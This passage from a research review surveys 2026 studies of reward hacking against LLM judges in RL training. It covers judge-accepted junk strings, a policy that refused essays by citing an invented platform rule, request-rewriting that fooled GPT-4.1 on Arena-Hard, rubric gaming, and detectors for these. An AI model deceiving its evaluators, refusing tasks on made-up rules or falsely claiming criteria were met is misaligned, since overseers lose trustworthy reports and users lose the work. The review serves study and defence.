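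The false-positive rate is still a useful guide to which flaws are at risk of being exploited. In the core runs, a randomly chosen exploited flaw had a higher false-positive rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one 93.7% of the time. For exposure, the figure was 97.4%. Ranking the judges by their accuracy on ordinary answers, with the least accurate counted as most at risk, was right only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Because there were only four core judges, this last result is weak evidence about judges in general, but accuracy did not protect the judges here.

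Exposure also helps explain why policies exploited one DeepSeek judge more often than the other. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies against both judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the original on 13%. On hard prompts, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. That was the only run where the original's highest exposure passed 1.92. No flaw with exposure below 1.92 led to exploitation in any of the 36 runs.

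### Predictions recorded before training

The researchers then recorded predictions in advance for ten more runs. In six of these runs, they planted only two kinds of worthless answer, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that the policy wrote one kind more often while the judge accepted the other more readily. Three of the six runs appear below.

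| Judge | Worthless answer | Share of policy's answers | FPR | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of advanced analysis | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
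| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the kind with the higher exposure, and did so within the range of steps the researchers had predicted. That range was wide, from step 33 to step 117 for the first run in the table, and in every run exploitation began earlier than the central estimate.

The other four runs repeated earlier ones with an added rule that rejected one kind of worthless answer, as a developer's patch might. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited flaw in three of the four, while the false-positive rate alone predicted the wrong flaw every time. In two runs, the rule blocked the string that the judge accepted most readily, and the policy exploited the same flaw as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the flaw the policy had originally exploited, and the policy switched to another after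 a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

Exposure predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first. In the first run in the table, the policy started with "{" but had switched to "Thought process:" by step 300. Once most answers in each group were "{", the group's average reward approached 69%, the rate at which the judge accepted that answer. The judge accepted "Thought process:" more often, so it could then earn more than the average. A developer who inspected only the final policy would see the second exploit and might never learn about the first.

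### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Every case of exploitation in the main experiment occurred on hard prompts, which the base policy solved 17% of the time on average. None occurred on easy prompts, which it solved 76% of the time, even for flaws with exposures as high as 9.4. The judges were no more lenient on hard prompts, accepting 14.7% of worthless answers on both kinds.

One reason is the way GRPO compares answers. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the answers, Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of an accepted answer as

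√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted about 20% of answers on hard prompts, which gave each accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9. On easy prompts they accepted about 64%, for an advantage of 0.7. One undeserved reward therefore had more than twice as much effect on a hard prompt as on an easy one.

A worthless answer also has to do better than the policy's real attempts. On average, its advantage is proportional to

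(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

For a string that the judge accepts 63% of the time, this quantity is about +1.1 when q is 20% and slightly below zero when q is 64%. On easy prompts, solving the problem gets at least as much reward as writing "{". Multiplying the quantity by how often the policy writes the string gives a score that separated exploited flaws from unexploited ones slightly better than exposure did, largely because flaws on easy prompts scored low.

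The hard and easy problems also came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause. If it is, developers face a trade-off, because a policy has the most to learn from problems it cannot yet solve.

The experiment was also limited to one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, problems with whole-number answers, and 14 kinds of worthless answer that researchers already knew about. A larger policy may find others, and nobody can calculate the exposure of a string that is not on the list. The planted strings are a bigger concern, because none of the three runs without them led to exploitation. Zhao and colleagues described a collapsed run which shows that planting isn't always necessary, but they did not measure how often their policy wrote "Thought Process:" at the start. Exposure therefore still needs to be tested on a flaw that a policy finds without help.

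### One run in sixteen

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports an exploit that arose without any planted strings. Su and collaborators trained four models on four mixtures of mathematics, general questions and questions without an answer. In one of the 16 runs, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o comparing its answers with reference answers. GPT-4o also graded the model on SimpleQA, a factual test not used in training. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o marked around 5% of the SimpleQA answers correct. The figure then jumped to about 95% within a few hundred more steps.

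Su checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. In a sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's answers correct, but only 6.7% of all its answers contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% before training. (The post's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the "correct" answers, which does not match its table.) Of the answers that GPT-4o accepted, 85% lacked the reference answer. Su does not explain why the score on this sample is much lower than the 95% in the training curve, but both scores far overstate what the model knew.

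The model had learned a style. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section. To test whether the style affected the judge, Su had GPT-4o reformat several models' answers without changing their content, then judge them again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This is good evidence that formatting affects the judge. However, Su does not report how many of the reformatted answers contained the reference answer, so the reformatting may also have corrected a few.

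The judge was consistent. When it graded the same answers five times, the SimpleQA scores it gave stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of answers got the same grade every time. It would have passed the Thomson developers' test for noisy judges. But the crude search for the reference answer exposed the problem immediately and took almost no computation.

Su then replaced the judge's long prompt, which was full of examples and special cases, with five lines asking whether two answers mean the same thing, and made the judge's sampling less random. The exploit did not reappear in many later runs with different models and data. The shorter prompt may have fixed the problem, but the exploit was already rare. If each run had a 1 in 16 chance of producing it, there would be a 28% chance that 20 more runs would all look normal without any fix. It would take 47 normal runs to bring that chance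 below 5%.

In other experiments, whether a run collapsed could depend on luck. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, ten runs on competition mathematics differed only in their random seed, and five collapsed, mostly into empty answers. For a rare string to take hold, the judge has to accept it, and the policy has to produce it early and often enough for training to reinforce it before better answers take over. When Lyu and colleagues ran their policy without planted strings against the fine-tuned DeepSeek judge, it wrote only 5 worthless answers of the known kinds in 76,800 attempts, and the run did not collapse. Su does not report repeating the original run with new seeds, so it is unclear whether that setup was unusually vulnerable or the run was unlucky.

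## Reasoning judges at Meta: a stronger judge that was still deceived

An obvious way to stop a policy from exploiting a careless judge is to have the judge reason through each answer before scoring it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this at Meta on open-ended requests such as essays and advice, which have no reference answer. Reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem, but when the researchers read one policy's answers, they found that it had learned to deceive its judge.

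### A reference judge and its imitators

Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it replies, as their reference check. It rated each answer from 0 to 9, mainly on how precisely the answer carried out the request, then on helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers also instructed it to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor, because policies in preliminary experiments had written such answers.

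The researchers used about 164,000 rated answers to train smaller judges, all Qwen3 models, to imitate GPT-OSS-120B. The judges without reasoning had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters and learned by supervised fine-tuning to output a score directly. The reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion. They first learned to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning along with its score, a process called distillation. They then trained with GRPO, earning a reward of

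1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

for predicting the score ŝ when the reference score was s. A prediction three points off earned 0.89, and an unreadable one earned −1. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their replies properly. The share of malformed replies fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps. During training, both the training judge and GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' answers to about 1,000 prompts not in the training data.

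### Larger judges only delayed the decline

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B peaked and then fell. With a larger judge, the decline generally came later and the peak was higher.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the decline. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, when training the Llama policy with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell in every run.

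Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar effect of size in school mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Wang trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters against three Qwen2.5 judges. The judges saw a problem and a proposed solution but no reference answer, and gave a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning.

| Judge's parameters | FPR before training | FPR late in training | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
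|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56% | 98% | 43% |
| 3 billion | 36% | 78% | 59% |
| 7 billion | 22% | 54% | 61% |

The policy had started at 61%, so training with even the largest judge produced no measurable improvement in its mathematics. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy rose by about five points. The errors the judges accepted were subtle. In one solution, the policy correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Factors other than the judge's size also mattered. With a smaller policy, judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three model families ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of wrong answers.

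### A high score for refusing to write an essay

Policies trained with the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters again earned nearly the maximum from those judges, but this time their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose as well, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, still declined in GPT-OSS-120B's scores, though less severely than those trained with a judge of the same size that did not reason.

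On these figures, a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters had succeeded where a judge more than three times its size had failed. The researchers then read the answers of the Llama policy trained with the reasoning judge. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, citing a made-up platform rule against such essays, and added an assessment that praised the refusal as correct. It used the same strategy consistently across 100 answers that the researchers inspected.

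GPT-OSS-120B gave the refusal 9 out of 9. In its written reasoning, it treated the invented rule as real, concluded that the policy had been right to refuse, and noted that the answer contained nothing adversarial. The rule appeared only in the text it was assessing, but once it had accepted the rule, a high score followed logically. Similarly, a judge in Huang and colleagues' experiment reasoned its way to accepting a lone "{".

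Liu and colleagues tried to fix the reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, by rewriting its prompt. They changed the format and structure, described this form of cheating specifically, and put extra rules in the system message, which the model is trained to prioritize. The judge still failed to detect the cheating.

### The policy also fooled a benchmark

The researchers next tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1. The judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model instead of scoring it. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for the 250 creative-writing prompts and o3-mini for the 500 "hard" prompts, which include software and mathematics problems. The policy won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons.

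Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy with a reasoning judge that picked the better of two answers. Each answer's reward was the share of other answers in its group that it beat. This policy did well on both parts of the benchmark. The table compares its win rates with those of some leading models of the time, after the benchmark's adjustment for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
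|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with scoring reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

A small model apparently outperformed most of the leading systems, including the one that judged it. Without the style adjustment, the policy trained with the pairwise judge won 99.2% and 97.2% of its comparisons.

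That policy had learned to exploit comparisons by rewriting the user's request to include extra requirements that its own answer met, and by repeatedly praising the result. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the additions as the user's own words, so it could mark down the other answer for ignoring them. On the hard prompts, the benchmark tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two it was given, but this did not stop the policy from winning.

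The policy had improved according to the training judge, the reference judge and the benchmark, which would normally reassure a developer. A reference judge reveals a problem when its scores differ from the training judge's. If a refusal deserves a 1, and the training judge gives it a 9 while the reference judge gives it a 2, the seven-point difference is a warning. If both give it a 9, there is no warning, and adding a third judge with the same weakness would not produce one. A program could easily have counted the refusals once someone had read the answers and realized that refusals were worth counting.

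The benchmark result has limits. The Qwen policies performed much worse on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so they may share training data or methods that make them vulnerable to the same tricks. The benchmark allows Gemini 2.5 as an alternative judge, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its results are more stable. Both OpenAI models date from 2025, and newer judges may resist these tricks.

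Judges from different companies can share weaknesses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a Qwen model on its own verdicts about its mathematics answers, then gave its wrong answers to a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges. All three judges accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, although the Llama and Gemma judges were not used in the training.

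### Agreement did not predict the outcome

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores matched GPT-OSS-120B's on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They also varied how the judges learned and how much they reasoned.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policies |
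|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
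| 8B, distilled reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | More severe hacking than medium effort |

The judge with the highest agreement was one of those that led to reward hacking. It did not reason, but it received a rubric that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each prompt. Rubrics had raised the original Qwen3-14B's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but after fine-tuning they added only two points and did not prevent the decline.

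Access to GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning affected training much more than agreement. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose for policies trained with the distilled judge and fell for policies trained with the judge that lacked the reasoning. Fine-tuning was also necessary. When the researchers used the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, the scores it gave rose quickly, while GPT-OSS-120B's improved only a little.

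More reasoning helped as well. The low-, medium- and high-effort judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before scoring. The low-effort judge also learned from fewer examples, about 125,000 compared with about 165,000 for each of the other two, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of reasoning.

Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning can matter more than supervising its verdicts alone. A less encouraging explanation is that a judge trained to reason like GPT-OSS-120B may inherit its blind spots, so a policy searching for the judge's mistakes will tend to find ones that GPT-OSS-120B also makes. A judge trained only on scores has to find its own way of reaching them, so it makes different mistakes, which show up when GPT-OSS-120B checks the answers. If so, distillation hid reward hacking in the Llama run from the reference check rather than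 preventing it.

Both explanations may be partly true. GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose slowly for hundreds of steps before they jumped, and some of that early gain may have been real. Human ratings of answers from different stages of training would help show how much.

### Was the reference judge at fault?

The results also support a more favourable view of reasoning judges. Their task was to predict GPT-OSS-120B's scores, and GPT-OSS-120B gave the refusals high scores, so an accurate imitator should too. On this view, the reasoning judges did their task correctly and the error was in the reference judge's scores, so the remedy is a better reference judge.

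This account of the experiment is largely right. The non-reasoning judges rewarded answers that GPT-OSS-120B scored poorly, whereas the larger reasoning judges mostly did not. But it gives developers limited reassurance, because they would normally choose the best available model as the reference and may have nothing better to check it against.

GPT-OSS-120B does reasonably well as a judge in some settings. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with a rubric for each prompt. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the criteria that the training judge marked as newly met. On medical questions, the share that the whole panel rejected stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, but climbed from 39% to 65% with the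 weaker GPT-4o-mini.

The panel's judges came from three companies but shared the same rubric. When they used it to compare medical answers, they preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when they compared overall quality without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate, and the rubrics put about 90% of their weight on what an answer should contain. Judges can therefore share a weakness through their instructions even when the models are unrelated.

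### When reasoning judges trained worse policies

A later study reached nearly the opposite result. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned to pick which of two stories received more votes on Reddit. It agreed with the votes on 79% of test pairs. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its choices, either directly or after reasoning.

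At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate than judges that answered directly. However, in seven of eight matched comparisons, the reference judge gave higher ratings to policies trained with the direct judges. The policies' best ratings differed by an average of 126 Elo points, which on the standard scale means the higher-rated policy would win about two-thirds of comparisons. By the end of training, policies trained with reasoning judges had also fallen an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for the others.

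Even among versions of the same judge, accuracy was a poor predictor of how highly the resulting policy was rated. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version that was 79.2% accurate produced a better-rated policy than the final one, which was 82.3% accurate.

The findings conflict less with those of Liu and colleagues than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues' reference judge gave only a verdict, so the smaller judges had no reasoning to copy. Their reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning alone, as did the Qwen3 judges that led to reward hacking at Meta when the researchers skipped distillation. In both studies, the most successful training judges also used the same approach as the reference judge, which was to reason at Meta and to answer directly in the story experiments. Raychev and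 colleagues suggest that their reference judge and the direct judges may share preferences inherited from the original Qwen3 models, which could explain some of the measured advantage. Two studies with different tasks and training methods cannot resolve the disagreement, but they give a reason to distrust any comparison in which one type of judge resembles the reference more than the other does.

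A check with another judge supports this caution. Raychev and colleagues had a much larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the two types of training, using the best-rated version of each policy. It preferred the policies trained with direct judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference.

Reasoning before a verdict did not reliably help in Zhang and colleagues' rubric experiments either. Asking the judge for a critique first produced the best policy in 3 of 16 settings, while asking for the verdict first and the critique afterwards did so in 12, including ties. The researchers suspect that an inaccurate critique can mislead a weaker judge into a wrong verdict.

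Raychev and colleagues examined the highest-rated outputs of one policy trained with a direct judge and found that 94% of its stories began with the same line, a problem the ratings did not reflect.

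## Rubric judges with planted biases: finding out when training went wrong

In the story experiments, the researchers noticed the repeated opening line only when they read the finished policy's output. A developer who finds such a habit also needs to know when it began, because checkpoints saved before then may still be usable. Several studies from 2026 look for that moment in rubric-based training.

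### One question and four criteria

The iron-tablet rubric in the first section had three criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues report in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) that rubrics in RubricHub-Medical, a training set of medical prompts, average about 30 criteria and have as many as 67. They reprint one for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The table has shortened versions of four of its 16 criteria. The weights and the two answers are made up.

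| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Links the risk to loose ligaments and bone growth | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Has a section titled "Upper Age Limit" | 2 | No | Yes |
| Contains the exact phrase "ligament laxity" | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **7/10 = 0.7** | **5/10 = 0.5** |

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) explains that dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria. Some rubrics also contain penalties with negative weights. In the formula from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a penalty lowers the numerator but not the denominator, and the result is clipped to between 0 and 1.

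Suppose answer B ends with a false claim that it gave the typical age range, and the judge gives it credit for this, raising its reward to 1.0. If A and B were the whole group, A's GRPO advantage would fall from +1 to −1 and B's would rise from −1 to +1, so training would favour the answer that never gave the age.

The weights can cause problems even when the judge makes no mistake. If the first criterion had a weight of 3, both answers would earn 5/8. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes this weakness of weighted sums, which lets a policy miss a critical criterion and make up the reward on easier ones. The real nursemaid's elbow rubric has many easy criteria. It also requires a brief, direct statement in one criterion and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors in another.

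Developers accept these problems because open-ended tasks have no reference answer, and a rubric at least shows which criterion earned the reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) adds that rubric rewards are less prone to over-optimization than a single overall preference score. But rubrics contain a lot of text to maintain. RubricHub-Science has 29,418 prompts with about 27 criteria each, or nearly 800,000 criteria, far more than a team could check by hand. The quality of the rubrics also affects results. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical test, after training on rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0 after training on rubrics written without them.

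### Why an ordinary run is hard to debug

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes an ordinary run in which the policy increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation that the prompt asked for. The researchers found such answers with a keyword search and had Qwen3-32B regrade them using a prompt that warned about shortcuts. The score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. By step 600, all eight answers earned full marks in 41.2% of the groups, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished between answers in those groups.

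The keyword search worked because the researchers already knew what to look for. Usually several biases act at once. A policy's answers may grow longer, more flattering and more heavily formatted in the same few hundred steps, and each change may earn reward through a different weakness in the judge. Nobody has a direct measure of true quality to compare with the reward. Nobody knows when training actually started to go wrong either, so nobody can check a tool's estimate of that point.

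### Planting a bias and timing its discovery

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias of their own. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two Qwen3.5-27B judges. One scores each answer against the rubric. The other checks only for a planted feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 when it finds it. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the sum of the score and the bonus, while the researchers record the two separately.

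The researchers planted four biases in the rubric judges: for particular words, for a tone of blessing or reassurance, for self-praise, and for a fixed format. For each bias, they trained one policy on HealthBench and another on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking.

To date its onset, they looked for the first step at which the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the planted feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. The thresholds for "noticeably" and "common" are a matter of choice, so they tried 12 combinations and took the step that came up most often. The table also gives the full range of steps and the estimate from a detector described below.

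| Data set | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset | Range | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

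The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It compares the odds of finding the planted feature in answers that did the task well with the odds in answers that did not. For self-praise the ratio was 0.53, so the odds were about half as high among the good answers. Wang and colleagues use this ratio to explain discoverability, meaning how soon a policy finds a bias. Ordinary training makes the feature more common if good answers already tend to contain it, so the policy soon collects the bonus, but discourages the feature if good answers tend to lack it.

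Within each data set, the onsets follow the predicted order, but each has only three runs, and both would fall into that order by chance one time in 36. The pattern also does not hold across data sets, since the bias for words had a higher odds ratio on VerInstruct than on HealthBench but took longer to appear.

The tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench never led to hacking. The researchers suspect the policy wrote answers with the favored tone or format too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them. That would fit the exposure measure Lyu and colleagues use to predict exploits before training.

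Exploitability concerns how a planted feature spreads after the model discovers it. In five of the six hacked runs, the feature spread quickly once hacking had begun. The exception was the format feature on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 had little effect on that speed, although a larger bonus made hacking start earlier. The spread was probably slow because the format was hard for a small model to write. When simply asked to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded every time with the words, 95% of the time with self-praise and 66% of the time with the format.

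Self-praise appeared last on both data sets but did the most damage on the matching test. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. A developer who watched only the first 400 steps would have missed the problem.

### An agent that reads the training logs

Wang and colleagues then built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the log of a training run. It gets the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards at each step, but not the separate bonus, and it can run its own analysis code. In successful cases, it compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut was, measured how common it was at several steps in between, and then looked more closely at the steps around the point where it became more common.

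The better of two versions missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where the onset was gradual, though the estimate still fell within the range. The average error on the other five runs was under eight steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was less accurate with every model the researchers tried. A simpler monitor, which judged samples from 16 fixed steps one at a time, raised no alarm on three of the six runs. A single answer that ends with a friendly phrase looks normal, and only a comparison across steps shows that nearly every answer has started to end that way.

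The agent was better at finding when hacking began than at identifying what kind it was. On HealthBench, its second version placed the start of self-praise at step 459, one step early, but labelled it a format template. In the HealthBench run where the judge had a bias for words, it labelled the hacking self-praise. An engineer who trusted those labels might repair the wrong part of the judge.

Two more facts call for caution. All six test runs contained hacking, so the results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. The researchers had also tried an early version of the agent on at least one of the six runs. That version, which used a different model and looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints, put the onset of hacking at step 631, where the shortcut was obvious, instead of step 116.

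A planted bias is also simpler than a natural one because it is a fixed bonus for one feature. Even the "clean" score comes from a judge with its own biases.

### Watching two judges drift apart

Yang and colleagues looked for hacking that arose without a planted bias. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered a separate set of test prompts, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, graded the answers. Claude did not supply the rewards because it costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

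They tracked four quantities:

- the reference judge's score
- the gap between the two judges' scores
- the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the reference judge rejected
- the reward on the training prompts, to make sure that a remedy did not merely slow learning.

In the main medical run, both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. By step 600, the reference judge rejected nearly half the criteria the training judge had accepted.

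A gap between the two curves is weak evidence by itself that training went wrong. If GPT-4o-mini always scored 30 points too high, the gap would be 30 points whether the policy was improving or getting worse, and both curves would rise and fall together. A constant bias cannot make one curve rise while the other falls, so that divergence is stronger evidence, and the step where it starts shows roughly when training began to go wrong.

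This reasoning assumes that the reference judge's bias stays constant, and it may not. If Claude marks templated answers too harshly, its scores will fall as templates spread, even if the content is as good as before. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and checked the answers themselves. Late in training, answers from the ordinary run consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every scientific answer hit the length limit, so the decline was probably real. It is harder to catch the opposite error, in which the reference judge's scores rise although the answers have not improved. The invented rule that fooled both judges at Meta would have raised both scores. Both judges here also used the same rubrics, so comparing their scores could not reveal a fault in the criteria.

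Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal calculated from the policy's own probabilities, without a second judge. In their experiments, it showed when a policy trained with a weak judge had stopped improving.

### Withholding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* is named for its remedy, which leaves out a random part of each rubric, usually 30% or 50% of the criteria, when calculating the reward. The remaining criteria are the same for all answers in a group and change at every step. The judge still marks the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

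For example, two answers might each be 4 points ahead of their group's average before normalisation, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both leads average 2 points, but the first is always 4 or 0, while the second is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvement than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

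The table compares the largest policies, which have 8 billion parameters. The peak is the best reference score in the run, and the other columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Peak reference score | Late reference score | Wrongly accepted criteria | Reward on training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% | 98.0% |
| Medical, half withheld | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 97.6% |
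| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% | 94.8% |
| Science, half withheld | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% | 95.7% |

Withholding criteria (dropout) slowed the decline but did not prevent it. A developer with the reference scores could do better by stopping training at the peak. On the scientific questions, the ordinary policy's peak score was ten points higher than the dropout policy's score late in training. Dropout would still help a team that cannot afford a reference judge.

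The medical gain of 1.9 points is also small for single runs. The researchers repeated only one setting, a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with half the criteria withheld, and the two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1% late in training, a difference of 3.1 points. The seven-point gain on science is more convincing.

Randomly dropping individual criteria works poorly when they repeat one another. The nursemaid's elbow rubric states the upper age limit in three ways. If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, and otherwise at least one still rewards the same text. Dropping similar criteria together removes the whole requirement half of the time. This variant had higher late reference scores in all six reported comparisons. However, the comparison for the repeated medical setting used the later run of each kind, and in the earlier pair ordinary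 dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

### What 100 alarms would mean

Another way to find hacking is to alter an answer without changing its content and score it again, as Su did with formatting. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) turned this idea into a detector in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. On language-model tasks, 74.2% of the detector's alarms were real (precision), and it caught 78.6% of real cases (recall).

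Out of 100 alarms, about 74 would be real cases and 26 would be false. Those 74 are only 78.6% of all the real cases, so there would be about 94 in total, and about 20 of them would raise no alarm. An engineer who checks the alarms by hand can remove the false ones but won't find the 20 missed cases.

The figures also depend on how common hacking is. If half of the test cases were hacked, the detector raised a false alarm on about 27% of the healthy ones. Early in a real run, perhaps 5% of answers exploit the judge, and with the same error rates, only 13 of 100 alarms would be real. The test is therefore more useful for detecting a rise in the alarm rate between two checkpoints than for deciding whether a particular answer is hacked.

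### Searching for mistakes before the policy does

REFORM, which Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) describe in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, looks for a judge's errors before policy training begins. It applies to reward models, not to prompted rubric judges.

REFORM looks for good answers that the reward model underrates by starting with a policy that tends to write good answers. At each token, it picks one of the policy's most likely choices that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. It looks for bad answers that score too highly by using a policy trained on reversed preferences and picking tokens that raise the reward. It keeps a generated answer only if the reward model now ranks the pair the wrong way round. Developers add the corrected pairs to the training data and retrain the reward model.

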